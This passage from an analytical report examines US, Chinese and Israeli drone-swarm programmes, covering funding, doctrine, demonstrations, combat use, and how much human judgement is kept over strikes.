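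The Pentagon accepted applications to the contest for less than two weeks, and no company could join after the first round, or "sprint", began. Companies must complete each sprint to reach the next, which sets a harder problem, and successful companies can move straight to further contracts. The launch notice did not name any entrants. Companies outside the largest AI laboratories also make this kind of software. Primordial Labs, for example, has a product called Anura that lets people direct uncrewed systems by speaking to them, though this does not show that it entered the contest.

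On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon described software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet and promised to publish the results when the challenge ends. The statement gives no number of vehicles, error rate or performance under jamming, so ten months after the launch the public evidence for the Orchestrator was a description of what it should do.

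### Human judgement and the dispute with AI firms

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article, adds that senior officials must approve lethal autonomous systems before anyone uses them.

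Defense One's opinion article warns that the directive won't work for thousands of drones because people could not oversee them all. The article is right that people could not supervise each drone, but a commander who chooses a target, limits the attack to a small area and ends it after ten minutes has exercised a good deal of judgement, even if software decides which drone strikes. The harder problem is the word "appropriate", which leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgement is enough. A ten-minute attack on a warship in open sea is very different from a three-hour hunt for launchers around a town.

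Paparo has said that if ballistic missiles were approaching his ships, he would want the defences on "full auto", because people might react too slowly. For a complex attack on an enemy, he would keep people in control, "because you're taking lives". This distinction is hard to apply to a swarm that protects a fleet by destroying missile launchers on land, because the swarm is both defending and attacking.

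AI companies can set their own limits on how the military uses their models, and this led to an open dispute in early 2026. In January the Pentagon issued three memoranda setting out what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as an "AI-first" programme at wartime speed. The Pentagon wanted to use commercial models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

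The Cipher Brief's article sides with the military, arguing that a model too restricted to work in combat is a liability. Commanders do need to know before a battle what the software will refuse to do. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. Both points can be true, and Anthropic's gives the Pentagon a practical reason for caution as well as an ethical one.

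If a swarm's model turns a spoken order into a list of tasks and a person checks the list, the model hasn't selected anyone to attack. But the same model could translate an order such as "destroy any launcher you find", starting an attack in which software selects every target. A company that permits translation of orders and forbids fully autonomous weapons would therefore need to know what the swarm does with the model's output.

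### How much money is there?

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for DAWG for 2027. This increase of about 24,000 per cent exaggerates the growth in total US drone spending, most of which previously went through other offices. For 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. For 2027 it plans to spend more than $70 billion, over four times as much, on both of these, some munitions and the jet drones that will fly beside crewed fighters.

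Reports disagree on where the DAWG money would come from. Oliverio treats $53.6 billion as part of the ordinary budget request, separate from the roughly $50 billion that Hegseth wanted from a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* puts $1 billion in the base budget and the other $53.6 billion in reconciliation.

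The congressional documents support Breaking Defense's account. The House Appropriations Committee's bill summary provides $1 billion for DAWG, the full base request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes an additional $3 billion as a way to build more of the drone effort into the base budget. Neither figure would make sense if the base request already contained $53.6 billion. Hegseth's $50 billion is therefore probably the same $53.6 billion, rounded down, and about 98 per cent of the DAWG request depends on reconciliation.

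Oliverio also gives the published breakdown of the $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Request (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 | 32% |
| Defences against uncrewed systems | $14.4 | 27% |
| Logistics under enemy attack | $13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 | 8% |

Collaborative autonomy is the budget line closest to swarming. Its $4.5 billion is about 20 times DAWG's entire budget for 2026 but only a twelfth of the $53.6 billion total, so the total is a poor measure of US investment in swarms. The small share need not mean a low priority, because software costs much less to copy than drones do. Oliverio calls the whole $53.6 billion the "Drone Dominance initiative", which makes it easy to confuse with the Army's $1 billion plan for 340,000 small drones.

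By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither the reconciliation money nor the annual defence spending bill. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Trump renewed his call for a $350 billion reconciliation package on 12 November, and that Hegseth called the weeks before the new Congress met "critically important". A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size was "not going to happen", though he thought a smaller one might still be possible, according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026).

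If reconciliation fails, DAWG would get $1 billion under the House bill, or probably $4 billion under the Senate draft, which spreads its drone money across the services. Either would be a large increase over its 2026 funding. But if DAWG divided $4 billion in the same proportions as in the request, collaborative autonomy would get only about $340 million.

The Pentagon chose reconciliation partly because it allows more time to spend the money, which suits technology that changes quickly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues against this approach because companies are more likely to invest in factories if they expect orders every year, and a single large payment doesn't give them that assurance. It adds that the Pentagon has been slow to use such money, having committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation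 funds almost a year after Congress approved them.

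## What has China built, and what does its military want swarms for?

China has tested trucks that can each launch dozens of small drones, and Chinese developers claim that one soldier can control more than 200 drones at once. The country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), hope to use swarms to scout, jam radars and exhaust air defences, especially in a war over Taiwan. The PLA has never used a swarm in combat, and most of what outsiders know about its tests comes from state television and the companies that built the equipment.

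### From record flights to launch trucks

The earliest PLA-linked patent application for swarming dates from 2009, six years before the US Navy announced LOCUST, according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank. The state company China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) then became known for record flights, including one in June 2017 with 119 drones, more than the Pentagon had flown in its Perdix test.

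CETC's later tests looked more like preparation for combat. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the US research organisation CNA, describes a test that a university in Nanjing reported in 2020. CETC sent up fixed-wing drones from a truck that could launch 48 at a time, and released others from a helicopter. The university said the drones changed formation, watched the ground and carried out precision strikes.

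In May 2021 the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), reported that CETC had tested a launcher for up to 200 drones. Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang, a professor at the air force's command college, told CCTV that this was an important step towards a "true swarm", so he presumably did not think the PLA had one yet.

Jiu Tian, a large drone that carries smaller ones, could carry a swarm within range of distant targets. Chinese sources claim that it can coordinate 100 small drones, but ISW, which reports the claim, does not describe a flight in which Jiu Tian released that many.

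On 20 January 2026 CCTV described a test by the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's leading science university. In the broadcast, as summarised by Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), the drones take off in quick succession, software divides up the tasks, and the drones switch between scouting, creating diversions and attacking. CCTV said that one soldier could control more than 200 of them. That would exceed the 130 real drones that one person directed in the US OFFSET trials of 2021, but the figure may be the software's limit rather than the number of drones that flew.

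The same caution applies to most of these figures. The 119 drones reported in 2017 all flew, but the figures of 200 for 2021 and 100 for Jiu Tian are capacities, so the numbers don't show that flights have grown steadily larger.

### The Atlas system

On 25 March 2026 CCTV released footage of Atlas, a CETC system made up of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV's *China’s drone swarm system shows precision strike capabilities* (2026) calls this the system's first full demonstration. CETC first exhibited Swarm-2 at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. The "2" implies a predecessor, possibly the truck from the 2020 report, which launched the same number of drones as Swarm-2.

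Each Swarm-2 carries 48 fixed-wing drones. The crew can fit them with cameras, jammers or explosives and choose the launch order, for example scouts first, then jammers to blind the defence, then attackers. The drones launch three seconds apart to avoid collisions, so a full load takes 2 minutes and 21 seconds. This is less than half the launch rate of the US Navy's rehearsal at Yuma in 2016.

CCTV claims that one operator in the command vehicle can control up to 96 drones, the full load of two launch vehicles. If both vehicles launched at once, all 96 would be airborne in the same 2 minutes and 21 seconds.

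For the demonstration, the engineers put three similar-looking targets on a test range, one of them a command vehicle. According to CCTV, Atlas scouted the range, recognised the command vehicle without human help, and launched drones that locked on to it in flight and hit it. CCTV does not say what scouted the range before the launch, but it may have been drones already in the air.

The footage is good evidence that the launcher works, that several drones can fly at once and that one of them can hit a vehicle, but it is poor evidence of a 96-drone swarm. The clip CCTV distributed lasts 79 seconds, too short to show even one full launch in real time, and it ends with an animation of a swarm.

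The choice of target doesn't prove that the drones cooperated either, because a single drone can pick out a vehicle using automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data. One success is also weak evidence that the recognition works, since a random guess would be right one time in three. Five correct choices in a row, with the vehicles rearranged each time, would happen by luck only once in 243 attempts. CCTV doesn't say how many runs there were or whether the engineers had trained the software on pictures of those same three targets.

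CCTV also mentions no jamming and no attempt to shoot the drones down. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes CETC engineers as claiming that the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". This could mean that the drones lose contact with the operator but can still talk to each other. If they also lose contact with each other, they would have to coordinate by watching their neighbours or follow a plan received before the jamming began. That would be a much bigger achievement, and the demonstration did not test it.

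### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation introduces machines such as tanks and aircraft, informatisation connects them through networks, and intelligentisation adds AI to command, logistics and weapons. In 2020 China's leader, Xi Jinping, made intelligentisation a priority for the PLA, and that year's edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a central PLA text, called it a "new military revolution". T2COM (2025), the US Army's training command, expects the PLA to aim for a fully intelligentised force by 2035.

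Swarms fit an older PLA idea, "system destruction warfare", which calls for paralysing an enemy by hitting its command posts, sensors and communications instead of wearing down its units one by one. A swarm could search for several of these targets at once and attack them together. This may be why CETC chose a command vehicle as the target for Atlas.

Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, gives three reasons to prefer swarms to single drones. Many small drones can do more damage than one, a mixed group can carry different sensors and weapons, and algorithms can process more information than a human operator. Wu thinks that a swarm of thousands or tens of thousands could lose hundreds of drones and keep fighting. This is plausible if the drones share the work, but no one has publicly flown a military swarm of that size. Wu also worries that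 an enemy could decipher the algorithms, and recommends giving each part of a large swarm its own encryption.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, judges that the PLA's ideas for swarms are more mature than its ideas for pairing drones with crewed aircraft, and more likely to be used in a war soon. But it considers neither "fully realised" (FlightGlobal). It also found that some army units had trained with swarms, but that details of actual deployment were scarce (The Washington Times, 2025).

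### Swarms in a war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island, and has not ruled out taking it by force. An invasion fleet would have to cross the strait and land under fire. In 2020 researchers at the National University of Defense Technology proposed uses for swarms in each phase, which Ditter sets out:

| Phase | Proposed tasks |
|---|---|
| Crossing | Watch enemy positions and the state of the sea around the fleet; deliver medicine, food and equipment |
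| Landing | Report small changes in the defence; lure radars away from the main force or jam them; attack strongholds and help hold the beachhead |
| Advancing inland | Clear obstacles; find targets for long-range weapons; lead the most dangerous attacks; protect crewed aircraft |

Some of these tasks are much more realistic than others. Drones can already scout and jam, but small ones with an hour or two of battery life would struggle to hold a beachhead. The researchers described Chinese work on swarms as still theoretical in 2020.

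A year later, PLA troops tried part of the plan. In July 2021 CCTV reported that an amphibious brigade had for the first time used a swarm to lead the attack in a large island-landing exercise. The video shows small drones with rotors scouting ahead of the troops. The Chinese magazine *Weapon* later wrote that some of the drones had carried jammers and others had made suicide attacks. CCTV did not say how large the swarm was, and neither account shows whether the drones coordinated with each other.

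Naval researchers are interested in drones for a different reason. A ship's radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so a missile skimming the waves can get close before it is detected. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 10 metres from about 31 kilometres away. A drone at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 240 kilometres. In 2023 researchers at the PLA Navy's Dalian academy proposed using drones to warn of Taiwanese anti-ship missiles. One drone with a good radar could do this, so the proposal is an argument for drones more than for swarms.

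In 2024 a team led by a PLA engineer, Chen Huijie, simulated a blockade of an unnamed island, shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only uncrewed weapons. Large drones watched from above 20 kilometres, smaller drones checked what the large ones had seen, and armed drones and radar-seeking missiles attacked. Adding more or better drones did not always help, but a large and varied enough force could control the island and the waters around it. The team assumed that most air-defence missiles could not reach the high-flying drones, which made the PLA's task easier.

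ISW expects the PLA to use swarms mainly to overwhelm air defences in Taiwan or at US bases in the region, so that its more powerful missiles can get through. This seems the most credible use, because the drones would need to do little more than arrive together and appear threatening.

### The American example

Ditter examined Chinese military journals, defence-industry publications and state media from 2019 to 2024 and found that China sought to speed up its work on swarms partly because its experts saw US advances as a threat. In 2021, contributors to the National University of Defense Technology's journal called for faster research for this reason. Others admitted that year that China had fallen behind because its researchers had concentrated on controlling large formations, while the Americans had moved on to combat missions. CETC's record flight of 2017 fits that focus on large formations.

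Two years later, *Weapon* magazine said that China was catching up with the United States or had even overtaken it. It argued that bureaucracy and the difficulty of controlling drones from a ship had stalled the US Navy's plans for a swarm-carrying ship, whereas China's progress was "quite encouraging". The magazine's sponsor is NORINCO, a state arms company with an interest in presenting Chinese weapons favourably. Researchers who want funding, by contrast, have an incentive to stress how far ahead the Americans are. These writings are therefore better evidence of how Chinese experts argue for swarms than of what persuaded their leaders.

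In 2022 some of these Chinese experts also cited simulations from the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked a destroyer with Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system. On average, 2.8 drones got through. The experts concluded that swarms could threaten warships.

The same is true of Chinese warships, and by 2024 PLA authors were calling for an effective and affordable defence against swarms. One group proposed a defence in layers:

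- More than 200 kilometres away, satellites and radars look for the swarm, and long-range artillery attacks its launchers.
- Between 200 and 50 kilometres, electronic warfare units disrupt the drones' communications while air-defence missiles shoot at them.
- Between 50 and 5 kilometres, the defenders add lasers, microwave weapons, guns and armed drones.
- Inside 5 kilometres, they also use smoke and decoys.

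Hitting the launchers is attractive because one shot can destroy dozens of drones, but it works only if the defender finds the trucks before they fire. For defence close to the target, China has NORINCO's new Hurricane 3000, which disables drones with microwaves. The company claims a range of 3 kilometres, which a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers in one minute. In January 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed a PLA Navy unit practising against several waves of attack drones. Morris and colleagues find it most noteworthy that drone warfare has become part of the PLA's annual training.

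### Victory through quantity

On 17 March 2026, PLA Daily published an article arguing that large swarms of cheap drones could win by numbers. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) explains that, according to the article, the pursuit of peak performance has driven up the cost of weapons, and mass-produced drones should take over some of their work. The article cites Lanchester's square law, which fits one-way drones badly.

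The authors recognise that fielding large numbers of drones depends on cheap production and on logistics that keep troops supplied with them. They also argue that morale matters less in a long battle because drones don't get tired or frightened. But they still want people to plan operations and respond to surprises. McCauley notes that other PLA writers share this view and that it raises doubts about how much autonomy the PLA will allow.

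McCauley thinks such ideas could shift PLA spending away from expensive aircraft, ships and artillery, but one newspaper article is not a change of policy. China has also found a cheap source of larger drones. ISW notes a Reuters report from March 2026 that China had converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighter jets into one-way attack drones. The jets have automatic flight control systems, but to be a swarm they would also have to coordinate with one another.

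### What the PLA asks companies for

Procurement documents provide evidence about the PLA that does not come from television. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the documents with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, surveillance and targeting.

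One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne vehicles at once over more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). Others were for ways to pass data within swarms of mixed vehicles, and between those swarms and satellites. Many had small budgets and delivery deadlines of only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas quickly. The request for 80 vehicles also suggests that the PLA did not yet have all the control software it wanted, despite CCTV's report of a 200-drone launcher in 2021.

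These requests are better evidence of the PLA's wishes than a television clip, because companies need accurate requirements to make an offer. But they do not show what the PLA received, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell which products worked or whether the PLA adopted them. The researchers had no classified documents, found no requests for major weapons systems and left most requests for autonomous vehicles to a later study. The original requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld the references as sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily check the findings.

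Spending is even harder to establish. Ditter cites a financial report on the Chinese drone maker Aerospace Rainbow that projected growth in China's military drone market from 6 billion yuan ($840 million) in 2023 to more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) by the end of the five-year plan in 2025. The estimate assumes that China spends on military drones at a rate comparable to the United States, so we can't use it to compare the two countries' rates.

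The PLA publishes some of its requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry. An earlier CSET study of 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. Suppliers that were neither state-owned enterprises nor research institutions won 764 contracts. However, many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read are open only to companies that have operated for at least three years.

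Civilian drone makers give China an enormous manufacturing base. DJI alone makes millions of cheap drones, Asia Times reports, and soldiers in Ukraine have turned many of them into weapons. This manufacturing experience would help China build the cheap drones that writers in PLA Daily want. It wouldn't by itself produce a swarm, because civilian camera drones don't need to divide up targets among themselves or work under jamming.

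Some smaller firms sell parts that could help. Hosford describes a camera module from Xuzhou Shuotai Technology that the company says can recognise targets for a small attack drone. Other products include radio links with a range of 100 kilometres and coatings that absorb radar, which seem unlikely to have many civilian customers. Hosford also thinks civilian firms' claims about autonomy and swarming make CETC's claims about Atlas more credible. The firms' claims show that CETC is not working alone, but they add little proof because the firms, like CETC, are trying to sell their technology.

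### Learning from other people's wars

China has not fought a major war in nearly five decades. Breaking Defense's opinion article *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) points out that many of the PLA's ideas remain untested in combat. PLA analysts therefore study other countries' wars closely. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) describes this effort as the most systematic of any outside power.

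ISW argues that the PLA interprets recent wars to fit what it already expects. On 25 March 2026, the day CCTV showed Atlas, PLA Daily published an article that treated the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East as signs that AI-driven swarms would come next. According to ISW, there has been little use of such swarms in those wars. Small drones that a pilot steers through a camera have done far more of the fighting in Ukraine, and ISW thinks the PLA underrates them because it had already invested in swarms and large, sophisticated drones.

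This criticism fairly describes the fighting so far, though ISW grants that the PLA's approach may prove better over time. PLA Daily's reasoning is also reasonable, since jamming does push armed forces towards more autonomy. The article on victory through quantity shows that at least some PLA writers value cheap weapons, but they want cheap drones that can act as a swarm.

Politics may be a greater obstacle. Xi has expelled more than 100 senior officials since 2022 and reduced the PLA's top decision-making body from seven members to two, himself included. ISW thinks such purges make officers afraid to question existing plans. That fear would be a handicap in drone warfare, where Russian and Ukrainian units constantly change their equipment to beat the other side's latest jammers.

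Some writers in PLA Daily want faster decisions because they consider drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (November 2026). They pointed to Delta, the software that Ukrainian forces use to share a picture of the battlefield. US analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let front-line officers decide for themselves. Distrust of officers could also make the PLA rely more on software, and Probasco and colleagues see this distrust as one reason for its interest in AI that helps commanders make decisions. The PLA could end up either controlling swarms tightly from the centre, which would make them vulnerable to jamming, or giving drones more freedom to act than the officers who launch them.

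China can also learn from Russia directly. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese troops took part in Russia's Centre-2026 exercise, according to InternetUA's *Росія навчає Китай застосовувати реактивні дрони, які атакують Україну* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Telegraph. Russia's defence ministry said the exercise involved more than 500 drones. Chinese state media reported that swarms passed targets to ground troops while drones, helicopters and robotic vehicles attacked mock defensive positions. Russian soldiers can teach Chinese troops what worked in Ukraine, but an exercise against mock positions doesn't reproduce an enemy that changes how it jams drones from week to week.

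## What is Israel's Legion-X, and how has Israel used swarms?

Legion-X is software and networking that lets one person direct a mixed group of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Its maker, Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company with more than 21,000 employees, also builds drones that Legion-X can control.

China has never used its swarms in combat, but the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) flew groups of Elbit drones over Gaza in May 2021, in what is widely called the first combat use of a swarm. The IDF says the drones helped to find targets, but it is much less clear how far they coordinated with each other.

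### How the software is built

*Legion-X*, a 2022 brochure from Elbit Systems, describes a central application that plans and manages the mission. Each vehicle also carries its own decision software, so it doesn't need the central application to direct every move. Adaptors let the system work with other makers' machines. Elbit says Legion-X can control any vehicle that supports ROS, a widely used set of open-source robotics software.

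This design mixes central and decentralised control. According to Elbit Systems' more technical brochure, *Legion-X AM-PM*, the software on the vehicles works "with or without constant connection" to the central application. If jamming cuts that link, the vehicles should be able to keep sharing the work. Elbit also claims that the network has no single point of failure, but that alone wouldn't let the vehicles plan a new mission without the central application. Neither brochure explains how the vehicles divide up tasks or how many Elbit has coordinated at once.

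The claim about boats has the least support, because Elbit's best-documented demonstrations used only aircraft and ground vehicles, and its recent announcements are mostly about those.

### One mission, from search to strike

Suppose an officer wants to find a rocket launcher hidden in a town. Elbit's brochures and a report on a 2022 demonstration, Williams, in *Eurosatory 2022*, suggest that the mission would go roughly like this:

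1. The operator picks a mission type from a list, such as "scan and discover", and enters the area, the duration, and the take-off and landing zones.
2. The software recommends which vehicles to send and plots a route for each. The operator can change the plan, for example by adding no-fly zones or setting flight altitudes.
3. The drones search the area, and automatic target recognition highlights possible launchers. When one drone's battery runs low, another replaces it.
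4. A drone or ground vehicle takes a closer look at a possible launcher and tracks it.
5. The operator confirms the target, and one or more vehicles attack it.

The third step shows why such software is useful even when the drones' own behaviour is simple. The Thor, a quadcopter that Elbit uses with Legion-X, can fly for 75 minutes and reach 40 km/h, according to Defense Update. If the town is 10 kilometres away, the round trip takes 30 minutes at that speed, which leaves 45 for the search. Keeping three Thors over the town at all times would take at least five in the air, plus others charging. A person could schedule this by hand, but would have less attention left for the search.

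For the last step, Elbit offers an armed version called TerminaThor. It can drop up to six 1.2-kilogram bomblets, according to *Israel orders Elbit UAVs for ground forces* (Lappin, 2024).

### What "human confirmation" covers

In the 2022 brochure, Elbit promises a "coordinated strike after human confirmation" but also offers levels of autonomy from remote control to "fully autonomous". The two are compatible if the vehicles fly, search and share out tasks by themselves, then wait for a person to approve before they fire. Elbit describes this arrangement in its urban warfare example. In another example, swarms protect troops by detecting, tracking and intercepting drones, vehicles and people, but Elbit doesn't mention approval there.

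Elbit promises that the system can wait for a person's confirmation before a strike, but this doesn't commit buyers to using it that way, and Elbit doesn't say whether a buyer could switch the step off. The promise also leaves open how much one confirmation covers. It would count as human confirmation if an operator studied each target for a minute, or if they approved strikes on ten targets with one click after glancing at ten small pictures.

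Elbit advertises both human confirmation and operation without a constant connection, but its brochures don't explain which takes priority when jamming cuts the link. The user's rules of engagement and the settings its software enforces therefore matter more than the brochures.

### Demonstrations and orders

Elbit demonstrated Legion-X at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris in June 2022 by live video link from Israel. Air and ground vehicles worked with soldiers to survey a mock urban area before an assault. Williams reports that the operator assigned the vehicles tasks from a set list, and the software then plotted their routes.

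Breaking Defense's *Legion-X* describes a second demonstration, which a reporter watched in person on 10 July 2023. Two quadcopters took off from containers in a field in central Israel, and two six-wheeled ground vehicles drove forward, one carrying a tethered drone and the other a machine gun. Drones scattered fist-sized sensors disguised as rocks or moss, followed a white vehicle, and tracked a man on foot before dropping a harmless munition near him.

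This is better evidence than a company video because an outsider saw the vehicles share a picture of the field and carry out a sequence of tasks. But Elbit chose the script, the group was small, and the report doesn't mention jamming, losses, or drones changing their plans in response to each other. An Elbit representative imagined a division of many thousands of soldiers using perhaps 15 separate swarms, so the company seems to prefer many small groups to one enormous one.

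In December 2024 Israel's defence ministry announced contracts worth about $40 million for Elbit to supply the IDF (*Israel MOD Purchases Advanced Drones and Autonomous Systems from Elbit Systems*, 2024). They cover scouting drones "capable of operating within Seek & Strike swarms", armed drones, small drones for attacks in cities, and communications equipment. The ministry didn't name the products, but Lappin thinks they probably include drones that use Legion-X. The order is good evidence that the IDF wants search-and-strike swarms, though the $40 million also covers other equipment, and drones that can join a swarm can also be flown individually.

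### Dominion-X and FUSE

In February 2025, Elbit Systems announced Dominion-X, which it calls a "next-generation" operating system for uncrewed vehicles. It does much the same job as Legion-X. Elbit lists its features as target recognition, homing on to a target, navigation without satellites and separate decision software for each vehicle. The company also rates Dominion-X at level 9 on the standard technology readiness scale, meaning that it works in real operations.

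On 9 September 2026 Elbit presented a wider range of products under the name FUSE, with Dominion-X at its centre. One product, PIRANI-X, is a swarm that searches for targets and strikes them. Elbit Systems says in *One2Many* (2026) that FUSE's systems have flown more than a million operational hours and that customers have received thousands of drones and hundreds of ground vehicles. CTech's *Elbit unveils FUSE to coordinate swarms of autonomous systems on the battlefield* also attributes these figures to the company. The figures cover whole product lines, and a thousand drones that each flew alone for a thousand hours would also total a million hours, so the total doesn't show how often the drones have worked as a swarm.

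Neither announcement mentions human confirmation of strikes. Press releases leave out many features, so Elbit may have kept the step, but a buyer who wants it guaranteed would have to put it in the contract.

FUSE will also supply Thor drones to the US Army through an American partner, Mistral, according to Ynet's *Elbit’s FUSE to supply THOR drones to US Army*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Army wants small units to use them for jobs such as scouting, relaying radio signals and carrying supplies. A single drone can do each of these jobs.

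### Gaza, May 2021

During 11 days of fighting in May 2021, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad fired more than 4,000 rockets and mortar shells from Gaza, many from launchers buried in yards and gardens. A company in Israel's Paratroopers Brigade that had previously provided mortar support used Elbit quadcopters to look for the launchers. The company got its methods from the Ghost Unit, which tests new equipment and tactics for the IDF.

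Each drone watched its own area of southern Gaza, according to The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021). When one detected a launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source. The company's commander said it flew more than 30 sorties with the swarms, which gathered intelligence and "assisted other drones" in attacking. Defense Update also credits the swarms with the strikes. The commander's account seems more reliable because he didn't claim the strikes for his own drones, although he had good reason to.

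In Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), Zachary Kallenborn, a US analyst of drone warfare, calls the Israeli drones a "true" swarm because they appear to have coordinated their searches, though he considers the swarm unsophisticated. He acknowledges in an article for the Modern War Institute that "not much is known about the event".

The more detailed accounts mostly describe drones communicating with people. Defense Update reports that the drones' observations went into Torch 750, the IDF's digital command network, which compared them with intercepted messages and other intelligence. Soldiers at the company's command post then assessed the targets. The journalist Seth Frantzman likewise described AI that combined data from several observation drones, according to the article *Frantzman* in The Australian Jewish News.

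The Times of Israel says that the drones communicated with each other, but none of these accounts describes neighbouring drones spreading out to cover the gap when one left. That would be a better sign of a swarm in the sense used here, because a group in which each drone watched a fixed patch and reported to a command post wouldn't need to be one. The accounts also don't name Legion-X as the software, so the operation is weak evidence for that product, even though Elbit built the drones.

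Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, questioned whether the operation was the world's first. He said only that it was one of the first times Israel had officially acknowledged using a swarm. He defines swarms more loosely than this report does, since he includes the drones in light shows.

Some later descriptions exaggerate the drones' autonomy. OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes them as fully autonomous and attributes numerous deaths to them. Kallenborn found no indication that the swarm decided whom to kill, and the assessment at the command post also suggests that people chose the targets.

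### Combat use since October 2023

Israel has used far more drones since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but the evidence for swarms has grown much more slowly. In December 2025 Yaron Sarig, who heads the defence ministry's AI and autonomy programme, called the Gaza conflict "the first robotics war". He said Israel had deployed tens of thousands of autonomous systems, "from drone swarms to agile ground robotics", according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025). He gave no date, unit or size for any swarm. His videos showed ground vehicles, including armoured bulldozers and personnel carriers, according to Breaking Defense's *Israeli official says Gaza conflict was ‘first robotics war’* (2025).

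The best-described case of drones working together comes from the founders of XTEND, an Israeli company, who spoke to Hambling (2024) for *Teams Of IDF Drones Work Together In Gaza Combat Missions*. One operator in Gaza manages three to five drones or robots. Most hover by doors and windows as fixed cameras and alert the operator to possible threats. Meanwhile, the operator flies one drone around the building and may then switch to a smaller one to search inside. Loitering munitions wait nearby to attack what the others find.

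This is one-to-many control, and it uses far fewer people than Ukrainian teams do, since they often need a pilot and a technician for each type of drone. But the operator does most of the coordinating by deciding which drone to fly next and where. XTEND prefers the word "team" to "swarm". Its radios let the drones relay signals for one another, but sharing a network does not mean they divide up a task among themselves.

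Most of the other evidence concerns large numbers of individual drones. A unit commander told Israel Hayom (2026) that soldiers have used the Atalef, a small explosive drone, against homes in Gaza and vehicles in Lebanon. Instructors at an IDF drone school told Ynet that thousands of Israeli systems are above the enemy at any moment. The IDF has 14 schools training 20,000 soldiers to use drones, according to The Jerusalem Post. Flying so many drones gives the IDF far more practice than a laboratory programme could.

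Some of this use has brought accusations of unlawful killing. Adeeb Shaqfa told NPR (*Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians*, 2024) that a quadcopter shot his son dead in Rafah on a quiet afternoon, then shot people who tried to help. The IDF said it was unaware of the incident, which it described as contrary to its directives. This account concerns a single drone, but it is relevant to promises that a human will confirm strikes, because a person can approve an unlawful one.

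During the war with Iran in March 2026, Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* reported that swarms could in some cases deploy autonomously to find and "neutralize" threats. The article gives no example of this in combat.

### Who wants swarms, and why

In Israel the army, the defence ministry and the arms companies work unusually closely together. The ministry's research directorate, the ground forces and Elbit jointly developed the systems in the $40 million order. In 2021 the paratroopers and Elbit adjusted the drones during the fighting. Eyal Zamir, who signed the 2024 contracts as the ministry's director general, is now the IDF's chief of staff. CTech reports that the ministry also signed contracts with 86 start-ups in roughly the first year of the Gaza war, five times as many as in the year before.

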